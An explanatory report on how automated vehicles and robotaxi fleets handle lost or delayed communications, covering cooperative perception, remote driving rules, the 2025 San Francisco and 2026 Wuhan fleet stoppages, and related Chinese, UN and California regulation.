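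*Set-Membership Estimation in Shared Situational Awareness for Automated Vehicles in Occluded Scenarios* (2021) describes a design that avoids this drawback. When something blocks the car's view, the car slows from its nominal speed to a "cautious" one. If a remote sensor covers the hidden area and detects no pedestrian, the car returns to nominal speed. The paper gives cautious speed as 30% of nominal, "slow" as 50% and "very slow" as 80%. These figures are probably reductions, since "very slow" has the highest, so cautious speed would be 70% of nominal, or 10.5 metres per second for a car that normally drives at 15.

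The design calculates a region that is certain to contain each detected object, as long as measurement errors stay within known limits. This does not help if the remote sensor misses a pedestrian. A designer could require a high probability that the area is empty before the system accepts an "all clear" message, but some errors would remain. Zheng and colleagues give 95% as an example of a threshold for treating another driver's intentions as known. If the same threshold were used for an "all clear", up to one in 20 accepted messages could be wrong.

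As a compromise, the car can respond to an "all clear" by driving faster and counting on harder braking, provided it can still stop within the verified road. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range* suggests that a car could drive faster where conflict is unlikely, as long as it can still make a fail-safe manoeuvre, even an uncomfortable one. If the car counts on emergency braking at 8 metres per second squared, 15 metres of verified road allow 13.3 metres per second, or 48 km/h. The 200-metre street then takes 15.1 seconds, which recovers about two thirds of the lost time. If the message is wrong, the car brakes hard but stops before it hits the pedestrian. This works only on a dry road, and it leaves no margin if the brakes or tyres perform worse than expected.

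Detection scores don't show which of these options is best. *An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation* (2026) points out that even a score for recovering hidden objects does not necessarily reflect a gain in safety, and proposes measuring the risk from blocked views instead.

### How long a message stays valid

Designers have to decide when shared data expires, and they need to treat reported objects differently from reported empty space. In a 2017 test of an automated car at GoMentum Station in California, a pedestrian's phone broadcast her position over a modified Wi-Fi chip. According to *Towards Full Automated Drive in Urban Environments* (2017), the car restarted its tracking if no message arrived for more than a second.

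If restarting deletes the pedestrian, one second is short. She may still be behind the van, and a car that had slowed down for her would speed up again just because the link failed. It is safer to keep her in the object list and enlarge the area where she might be. At a walking speed of 1.5 metres per second, its radius reaches 4.5 metres after three seconds. The area soon covers the whole hidden space, and the report then means only that someone might be there. The car can then delete the report without increasing the risk, because v_own is already based on that assumption.

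An "all clear" becomes unreliable from the edges inwards, because people can enter the area after the last measurement. This matters for a car that drives faster because of shared data. To slow from 15 to 10.8 metres per second, it needs 0.3 seconds to react and 0.8 seconds to brake, about 1.1 seconds in total. A person running at 3 metres per second covers about 3.4 metres in that time, so the roadside unit must have confirmed that the hidden strip next to the road was empty to a depth of at least 3.4 metres. If the last message was already 0.2 seconds old, the depth rises to 4 metres.

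These figures assume hard braking as soon as the link times out. Braking this hard is uncomfortable and might surprise the driver behind. Slowing at 2 metres per second squared takes 2.4 seconds including the reaction, so the empty strip must be 7.1 metres deep. If the unit can't observe that far, the car should either not use the higher speed or start slowing at the first missing message instead of waiting for the timeout.

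Expiry times protect against a lost link but not against an "all clear" that was false from the start.

### Switching to ego-only perception

The safest design continuously runs an independent ego-only detector alongside the network that fuses shared data. The car calculates v_own from the ego-only results, and the fusion network can only add objects. Otherwise, a fusion network that mishandles missing data could remove a cyclist whom the car's own sensors had detected, and the car would drive too fast. Running a second detector takes extra computing power. *Active Visual Perception* (2025) applies a similar principle to groups of robots and drones, which should keep their basic abilities when their network becomes unreliable.

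A car can also use a single detector and change its input. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic LinkDreamer*, tested this with pairs of moving cars from the V2X-Real recordings. While the link works, the ego vehicle can request its partner's full features or a small summary. During an outage, it can use only its own features, reuse the last features it received from its partner, corrected for motion, or predict the missing ones with a neural network.

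A controller chooses among these options. Its training minimises the expected sum over time of

C = L + λ_b · B + λ_l · T + λ_u · U + λ_s · S

L is the estimated detection error, B the amount of data sent, T the processing and transmission time, and U the uncertainty of a prediction. S is 1 if the controller switches options and 0 otherwise, which discourages rapid switching. The λ values weight the terms. The controller cannot use a prediction whose uncertainty exceeds a fixed limit.

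The table gives average precision on frames in which the link was down.

| Method | IoU 0.5 | IoU 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Ego-only | 83.40 | 65.59 |
| Collaborative detector without its partner's data | 82.50 | 68.43 |
| Always reuse the last features | 85.10 | 70.80 |
| Always predict | 86.45 | 62.70 |
| Refresh at fixed intervals | 89.10 | 72.47 |
| LinkDreamer | 90.95 | 73.31 |
| Partner's data always available | 91.60 | 77.44 |

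Always predicting finds more objects than reusing old features but places them less accurately, so it has the lowest score at a threshold of 0.7. LinkDreamer recovers 93% of the loss at 0.5, the figure the paper emphasises, but only 54% at 0.7. It also holds up in longer outages, scoring 89.40 at a threshold of 0.5 after seven to ten frames without data, compared with 78.20 for the detector that simply lost its partner's data.

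The size of the gain is hard to explain. None of the three options available during an outage scores above 86.45 by itself, yet switching between them reaches 90.95. Choosing the best option for each frame can beat using any one of them throughout, but Liu and colleagues show only an example of the controller's choices and don't report how often it made each one.

The comparison also provides little evidence about an independent ego-only detector. According to the paper's formulas, the ego-only mode feeds zeros into the collaborative detector in place of the partner's features. This should give the same results as losing the partner's data, but ego-only is better at one threshold and worse at the other. Since the comparison doesn't show that a separate detector would be more accurate, the reason to use one is to keep a fault in one detector from affecting the other.

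LinkDreamer's best result requires sending an average of 0.62 MB per frame, which would take about three seconds at the rate Wu and colleagues measured on a real link. A version that sends only 0.011 MB per frame, which would take about 55 milliseconds, scores 87.85 at a threshold of 0.5. This result is more realistic and still above ego-only detection.

Liu and colleagues had no radio measurements, so they simulated outages based on how far apart the cars were and what obstacles stood between them. Their simulated link fails when its quality stays below one threshold for several frames, and recovers only above a higher one. A real car would need a similar gap between the two thresholds. Liu and colleagues measured only detection, so the effect of the switching on driving is unknown.

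The share of missing data could also trigger the switch. *Pragmatic Heterogeneous Collaborative Perception via Generative Communication Mechanism* (2025), which introduced GenComm, replaced random parts of each message with zeros. Collaboration still improved detection when up to 40% of the message was missing, but could worsen it when more was lost. A car could count the missing parts and discard any message missing more than 40%, although the right limit would differ between detectors.

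### Parking guided by the garage

In automated valet parking, the owner leaves the car at a drop-off point and the car drives to a space with no one inside. ISO 23374-1, *Intelligent transport systems* (2023), classes this as Level 4 driving within a prescribed area of a parking facility. According to the standard, the vehicles, the facility's equipment and the users' side are separate subsystems that different organisations often supply.

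If the garage's sensors provide the only view, the car has no slower ego-only mode, so it has to stop. At 10 km/h, with the same reaction time and braking as before, stopping takes 1.6 metres. The stopped car is mostly an inconvenience, since it is empty and in a garage lane.

The most dangerous message to lose here is an order to stop. ISO lists stop commands among such a system's functions, for example in response to what other people in the garage do. A car that drives until it receives a stop command will keep going if that command is lost. Designers can avoid this by making each message a permission to drive for a short time, such as 0.3 seconds. The car then stops when messages stop arriving, whether the system stopped sending them or they were lost.

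This means that every interruption leaves a car stationary, which may block a ramp. ISO therefore also covers remote assistance and recovery for cars that cannot continue automatically.

A break in communication must have the same meaning for the car and the garage, even if competing companies built them. *Automated Valet Parking Systems*, from the German car industry association (VDA), addresses the wider problem of compatibility. It supplements the ISO standard with signals for communication between cars and garages from different manufacturers. Its recommendations are voluntary.

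### Remote driving and delay

A remote driver usually works from the car's own camera images, so if the link breaks, the car still has working cameras but nobody to interpret the images. Germany has regulated remote driving since 1 December 2025 under the *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), an ordinance that expires at the end of November 2030. It treats the remote person as the car's driver, allows them to drive only one vehicle at a time, and limits the speed to 80 km/h.

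The ordinance limits the sum of two delays to 0.2 seconds. The "glass-to-glass" delay runs from when a camera captures an image until the driver's screen fully displays it. The command delay runs from the driver's input until the command reaches the steering or brakes. At 50 km/h, the car travels 2.8 metres in 0.2 seconds.

If the total delay T exceeds the limit, the control station must calculate and display a lower speed at which the car travels no farther during the delay than it did before:

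v_new = v · 0.2 / T

At a delay of 0.25 seconds, the speed limit falls from 50 km/h to 40. If the delay persists, the calculation starts again from the reduced speed, so the limit falls to 32 km/h and then to about 26. These further reductions are more than the formula requires, since 40 km/h already restores the original 2.8 metres, but they gradually bring the car towards a standstill if the link stays slow. The remote driver has to slow the car, taking the traffic into account.

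The limit seems achievable with good mobile coverage. The average 5G round trip that Zhang and colleagues measured would leave about 180 milliseconds for the camera, video compression and display. However, they used small messages rather than video, and a few round trips took far longer. Waymo's median delay for remote advice within the United States, 150 milliseconds each way, would already exceed the limit.

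### When the remote driver's link breaks

Slowing down does not solve a complete loss of connection. The ordinance requires the car to detect the loss itself and reach a minimal risk condition without endangering others. According to the Bundesgesetzblatt, the car must stop in as safe a place as possible and switch on its hazard lights. The driving functions used to stop may be less capable than those of a highly automated car, so an operator does not need a complete self-driving system as a backup.

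The ordinance sets no maximum time for detecting a lost link. With a timeout of 0.3 seconds and braking at 5 metres per second squared, a car at 80 km/h needs 56 metres to stop, and it must stay in its lane for the whole distance. Repeating the last steering command could take it off the road where a bend begins or ends.

Several other requirements reduce the dependence on a single link or a single stopping function:

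- The data transmission must include redundancy, for example more than one radio connection.
- The car needs an automatic emergency braking system that is not functionally identical to the system that brings it to a minimal risk condition. On motorways, the same applies to lane keeping.
- The operator must document network coverage and bandwidth along the roads it wants to use. The authority must check whether places with poor reception, such as tunnels and narrow streets between tall buildings, are suitable.
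- The authority must test the stop under real conditions in the approved area.

After such a stop, remote driving may resume only after someone has identified and removed the cause. This prevents a weak connection from repeatedly starting and stopping the car, but even a brief interruption can leave the car stopped at the roadside for some time.

The ordinance will also produce field data on how often links fail. Cars must record connection delay and available bandwidth throughout every remote drive. For every broken connection, near miss or accident, the operator must store the data from ten seconds before to ten seconds after the event and send it to the Federal Motor Transport Authority without delay. Operators must also commission an independent scientific evaluation, with a final report 36 months after they register a vehicle, so the first of these reports may not be due until December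 2028.

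## Two fleet-wide robotaxi stoppages and the rules on lost connections

A single robotaxi that stops in its lane after a fault mostly inconveniences the drivers behind it. Many robotaxis stopped in traffic in San Francisco on the evening of 20 December 2025, and in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026. The San Francisco cars were waiting for answers from remote staff, but the cause in Wuhan is less clear.

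### San Francisco: more questions than staff could answer

A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the city's electricity customers, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every driver halts and then takes a turn. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that a car may also request that a remote employee confirm its choice before it crosses. The company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment and says they worked well in smaller outages.

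During this outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but requests rose so sharply that the staff fell behind, and cars stood still while they waited for a reply. Waymo suspended its service on Saturday evening, had the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It resumed service on Sunday afternoon.

Waymo's account does not give the number of stalled cars, and Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported in January that the company had still not provided one. Figures came out at a city hearing on 2 March, where officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026).

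The transportation agency SFCTA (2026) instead says that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled. That is probably a misreading. Fortune puts Waymo's San Francisco fleet in the hundreds, so some cars must have stopped more than once. If all the long stops happened at dark signals, there was about one for every four or five crossings. Waymo declined to say at the hearing how long its cars had blocked traffic, so the figures do not distinguish two-minute stops from hour-long ones.

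KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) quotes a Waymo spokesman who said the company's roadside staff or tow trucks had to retrieve cars 62 times, and first responders moved a car themselves in two other cases. According to SFCTA, at least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage.

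### Whether the mobile network also failed

The newsletter Tech Brew writes that the mobile network was down during the outage and that this added to the traffic jam. Waymo's account does not mention network trouble, and at the hearing its representatives blamed the surge in requests. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith also considered a loss of wireless communication, but he called this speculation and said he had not asked Waymo whether its cars had backup connections.

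The backlog of requests is evidence against a complete network failure. A request can join the queue only if it reaches the company, so many of the cars must have had a working connection. Some neighbourhoods may still have lost coverage, and cars there would also have waited for an answer, so a count of stopped cars can't show how many were disconnected. Waymo's connection records could show this, but the company has not published them.

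Waymo's remote staff work as far away as the Philippines, and city supervisors asked whether this had made matters worse. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, replied that the location had not contributed. Waymo's published figures for connection delay support him on the technical point, since connecting to a centre abroad adds a tenth of a second each way, which hardly matters when a car waits for minutes.

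### How the waiting time grows

An invented example shows how a remote-assistance centre can work well for years and then fail within an hour. Suppose ten employees each need one minute on average to answer a request, so together they can answer ten a minute. Requests arrive at random times, and some take longer to answer than others. Standard queueing theory then gives these average waits before an employee picks up a request:

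| Requests per minute | Share of staff time in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60% | 1.5 seconds |
| 7.5 | 75% | 7 seconds |
| 9 | 90% | 40 seconds |
| 9.9 | 99% | almost 10 minutes |
| 15 | 100% | Grows by 30 seconds every minute |

An increase from 6 requests a minute to 9 costs less than 40 seconds, so a manager who watches the average wait gets little warning. Above ten a minute, no stable average exists. If λ is the number of requests per minute and C the number that the staff can answer, a request that arrives t minutes after the overload began has to wait about

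W(t) = (λ − C) · t / C

With 15 requests a minute, 300 cars are waiting after an hour, and the newest will wait half an hour. Even if the lights then come back on and requests fall to 6 a minute, the staff reduce the backlog by only 4 a minute and need another 75 minutes to clear it.

In a real fleet, the wait levels off instead of growing without limit as it does in the formula, because a car that is already waiting does not send a request about the next junction. Suppose the 15 requests a minute come from 300 cars, each of which sends one request for every 20 minutes of driving. Once 100 of them are stopped in the road, the other 200 send ten requests a minute, which is as many as the staff can answer. The queue then stays at about 100 cars, a third of the fleet, and each request takes about ten minutes.

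This calculation assumes that the staff always work at full speed. Smith suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can make delays much longer than the shortage of staff alone would. He also points out that some robotaxis blocked others in San Francisco. If the car at the front of a line of stopped cars is hundredth in the queue for help, answering the three cars behind it first won't get them moving. A better system would first help the car that blocks the most others.

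People calling Waymo also faced long waits. One of the city's emergency dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's phone line for first responders. A stalled car adds to both queues, because it sends its own request and leads someone in its way to call.

### Wuhan: a suspected system failure

Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that police in Wuhan began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m. about robotaxis blocking the road. The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Traffic officers and Apollo Go staff went to the scene. In a briefing early the next morning, the police said that nobody had been injured and that they suspected a system failure had caused the disruption.

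Tech Brew reported that over 100 cars stopped, out of more than 1,000 in the city. Some stopped in the fast lane of an expressway with traffic passing on both sides, and there were collisions. Passengers reported that the cars' emergency buttons did not work. One student took 30 minutes to reach a customer service representative, and no help arrived.

"System failure" could refer to a fault in a cloud service, a software update or a component that every car carries. Tech Brew explains that robotaxi companies run routing, navigation and remote assistance on shared cloud systems, so a fault there can stop many cars at once. This is plausible, but the newsletter describes it as a general weakness of such fleets and cites no evidence that Baidu's cars lost their connection. It adds that it is unclear why the cars did not pull over.

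The known facts only partly fit a lost connection. More than 100 cars stopped on one evening, almost certainly from a common cause. But if the whole fleet depended on one cloud service and that service failed, most of the 1,000 cars should have stopped. The fault may have affected only some of the servers, or observers may have counted only the cars on busy roads. The cars may also have lost contact and then stopped exactly as their designers intended. In that case, the failure lay partly in treating an expressway lane as an acceptable place to stop.

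### "When in doubt, stop"

Both fleets appear to have followed a rule that most people would endorse, that a car should stop when it is unsure what to do. The reasoning is that a stationary car endangers nobody, so stopping is a safe response to any kind of doubt. The other premises are that stops are rare and independent of each other, so traffic can absorb them one at a time, and that somebody will come and clear a car that can't get going again by itself.

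A stationary car is dangerous in the fast lane of an expressway. A driver who approaches at 80 km/h, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 83 metres to stop. If a van ahead hides the stationary robotaxi and changes lanes at the last moment, the driver may have much less room. The collisions in Wuhan show that the danger is real, although nobody was reported hurt. In San Francisco, the stopped cars endangered people who were nowhere near them, such as the patient whose ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

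For this reason Smith distinguishes between a minimal risk condition and a mere pause. If a car waits in an active lane in a way that a human driver would not, he does not consider that an acceptable end state. He says such a car should arguably count as Level 3, where a human must be ready to take over, instead of Level 4. For four years he has pushed for the international definition of the minimal risk condition to set a minimum standard for where and how a car may stop.

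For a long time, nobody outside the companies could check whether stops were rare. In its slides *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), the City & County of San Francisco reported that it did not know how many unexpected stops driverless cars had made in the city, because the operators did not disclose the number, though it did have almost 600 reported incidents. Even a low rate of stops on ordinary days would not show how many cars will stop together on a bad day.

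The cars did not fail independently in either city. Every Waymo car in the blacked-out area met the same dark signals with the same software, sent the same kind of request and depended on the same staff. Engineers would call this a common-cause failure, although no component had broken. The cars also affected one another directly. Sam Gebler, the president of the local firefighters' union, told KQED that robotaxis sometimes travel in a long line and that the whole line stops if the first car cannot determine how to proceed.

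How quickly crews can clear stuck cars depends on how many get stuck at once. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each car in a fleet of 1,000 gets stuck once in 1,000 hours and a crew needs 30 minutes to remove it. If the stops are independent, there is about one an hour, and one crew is busy half of the time. If 100 cars get stuck at once, the same crew needs 50 hours, and ten crews need five. A company that plans its recovery staff from the average number of stops will therefore have far too few people when many cars get stuck together.

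In San Francisco, this work partly fell to the city. The fire department's deputy chief, Patrick Rabbitt, said firefighters could not always reach Waymo by phone, and that remote staff who did answer were sometimes unable to move the car. City officials and Waymo agreed at the hearing that the company relied too much on first responders to remove its cars.

### The case for stopping

It would still be wrong for a car to drive on regardless. A moving car that misunderstands a junction can kill someone within seconds, while a stopped car usually leaves time to fix the problem. In San Francisco, police officers directed traffic by hand at some of the dark junctions, where a car that simply followed the rules for a four-way stop could have driven into the path of traffic an officer had just waved through. Human confirmation is most useful in unusual situations like this. Waymo says its cars crossed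 the 7,000 dark signals without incident, and the checks may be part of the reason.

The value of a check has to be weighed against the time it takes. If p is the probability that an unconfirmed crossing ends in a crash that the check would have prevented, H the harm of that crash and S the harm done by waiting, the car should wait as long as

p · H > S

Suppose, using invented figures, that one crossing in 20,000 would end in such a crash, and that the crash is as bad as blocking a lane for 100,000 minutes. The check is then worth a wait of up to five minutes. On an ordinary day the answer comes within seconds, so asking is clearly right. When the queue makes the wait ten minutes, asking does more harm than good, although nothing about the junction has changed. The harm also rises faster than the waiting time, because each additional stopped car makes it harder for the others, and for ambulances,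 to get through.

The designers could therefore give each request an expiry time, as they would for a message from a roadside unit. If no answer arrived in time, the car would use a fallback that does not need one, such as turning off the main road and parking. Waymo's cars could evidently do this, since the company ordered them to later that evening. Parking would preserve most of the benefit of stopping while keeping the lane free. It would not help a car that is boxed in or has lost the sensors it needs to reach the kerb, and a crowded city might run out of parking spaces.

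### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main remedy is to reduce how often its cars ask remote assistance for help. The company has updated its cars with information about regional power outages so that they cross junctions where the traffic lights are out more decisively. Jain told the hearing that Waymo can now notify the whole fleet of an outage, and that cars which then meet dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance".

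In the example with 300 cars, if each car sends one request every 40 minutes of driving instead of every 20, the total falls from 15 requests a minute to 7.5, and the average wait falls to a few seconds without extra staff. Waymo also described a system for handling urgent problems first, more training for the people who answer its emergency line, and better staffing during major incidents. It did not give the number of additional staff.

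The new message reaches the cars over the mobile network, and a long power cut can shut down the network's base stations, a weakness that the December outage may not have exposed. Cars that never received the message might then go back to requesting confirmation when they could not reach anyone to give it. A car can avoid depending on the message by inferring the power cut itself, since three dark signals in a row are good evidence of one.

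With fewer checks, the cars also depend more on their shared software. If it misjudges a certain type of dark junction, every car in the city may make the same mistake there and drive on without first asking a human. That would be a common-cause failure, just as a fleet-wide stoppage is.

The changes were also specific to power cuts. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reports that on 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show. Others stopped in traffic lanes and trapped shuttle buses. The lights were working that evening, but the crowds were unusually large. Mayor Lurie asked the state to require companies to prove they are ready for such events before deploying their cars.

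Smith notes that specialists had called for this kind of planning well before the outage. In late 2024, a federal advisory committee recommended emergency plans for transport systems, including an analysis of their resilience. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley had asked for plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed remote assistants and overwhelmed retrieval crews, at least the last two of which occurred in San Francisco.

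### China's mandatory standard

China published GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory national safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving systems, on 30 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers passenger and goods vehicles, but not automated parking. According to the industry ministry's summary in CCTV News' *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), a system must drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human. The standard also sets out when and how a vehicle must carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre. The summary does not mention lost connections, but TechNode lists remote assistance among the subjects of the final text.

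The February 2026 draft contained more on this point. The law firm Sidley Austin describes it, from a machine translation, in *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026). For Level 4 cars, the draft limited remote staff's role in driving. It allowed remote assistance in situations the system cannot handle, such as collisions, malfunctions and passenger requests, and it required that communications with the remote assistants be monitored.

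Sidley's account does not specify what a car must do after it detects a lost connection, so the draft's general provisions on minimal-risk manoeuvres presumably apply. One that would have been relevant in Wuhan requires the system, if a user fails to take over, to be able to change lanes and reach a place where it can stop without obstructing traffic. But a robotaxi has no such user, and Sidley finds the requirements for Level 4 much briefer and more general than those for Level 3. The draft also relies on words such as "appropriate" and "sufficient", which leave much to the discretion of the authorities that approve each model.

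The draft would limit remote assistance to situations that the car can't handle. This arguably excludes checks like Waymo's, in which a car that can cross a dark junction by itself requests confirmation to be safe. If the final standard keeps the limit and regulators read it strictly, it would discourage these checks, which caused the backlog in San Francisco but may also make the cars safer.

Work on the standard began in 2025, so it was not a response to the Wuhan stoppage. SESEC (2026), a European office that follows Chinese standards, records that the ministry opened the draft for comment on 12 February 2026, almost seven weeks before the cars stopped. Under the transition periods proposed at the time, already approved models would get about another year after July 2027 to comply.

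Some Chinese cities have more concrete rules. The online guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), compiled with the help of language models, summarises measures that Shanghai put into effect on 30 October 2026 for driverless cars in tests and demonstrations. If such a car is immobilised, the operator must send staff to it within 15 minutes. Each remote safety officer normally supervises one car, or up to three with special approval.

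By comparison, KQED reports that Waymo has 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The jobs differ, since a safety officer watches over particular cars and Waymo's staff only answer requests. But in both cases, the number of cars per person limits how long a car can wait for an answer. If every car asks at once and each answer takes a minute, the last of three cars waits two minutes and the last of 43 waits 42 minutes. With at most three cars per safety officer, a fleet of 3,000 would need at least 1,000 officers on duty.

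### The UN regulation

The United Nations body that harmonises vehicle rules adopted a global technical regulation on automated driving systems, GTR No. 26, in June 2026. A related instrument is UN Regulation No. 185. China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* lists the main subjects of GTR No. 26 as core technical requirements, the manufacturer's safety management, documentation, testing, and the monitoring of cars after they enter service. The list does not specifically mention failed connections or overloaded assistance centres.

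The closest indication of the UN regulation's technical content comes from China. Sidley writes that the Chinese draft relied heavily on the UN text, which was still pending at the time. After both were final, SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* (2026) describes the two as aligned, but notes that the Chinese standard adds finer distinctions between Level 3 and Level 4 and test scenarios suited to local traffic. Any given provision in the Chinese standard may be one of these additions and may not appear in the UN regulation.

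More detailed UN rules are some years away. Seven parties, including China, the European Union and the United States, proposed a second phase of work in November 2026, according to the same guide to Chinese standards. They aim for draft amendments by January 2028 and a final round by January 2029.

The German ordinance on remote driving is more specific about lost connections than the UN regulation or the Chinese standard, as these summaries describe them, but it would not have applied to either fleet.

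### California's rules

In California, state agencies regulate robotaxis, and cities have little say. The clearest requirement on remote staff comes from AB 1777, a 2024 state law. It required operators to provide, by 1 July 2026, a telephone line on which first responders can reach a human within 30 seconds. According to SFCTA, the law also governs how driverless cars respond when emergency services close off an area. The law was not a response to the outage, which happened more than a year later.

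The dispatcher's 53-minute wait in December was more than 100 times the limit now set by law. To meet that limit during a citywide failure, a company needs enough people to answer calls at their peak, because the number of calls rises with the number of stopped cars. Waymo did not say at the hearing when it would have that capacity.

A company may answer every call within 30 seconds and still leave a car in the road, because the limit covers only the time a firefighter waits to reach a person at the company. If the car has lost its own connection, that person can't move it, and the firefighter has to wait for a tow truck or push the car aside. Shanghai's 15-minute limit covers only the part of this delay before a member of staff arrives.
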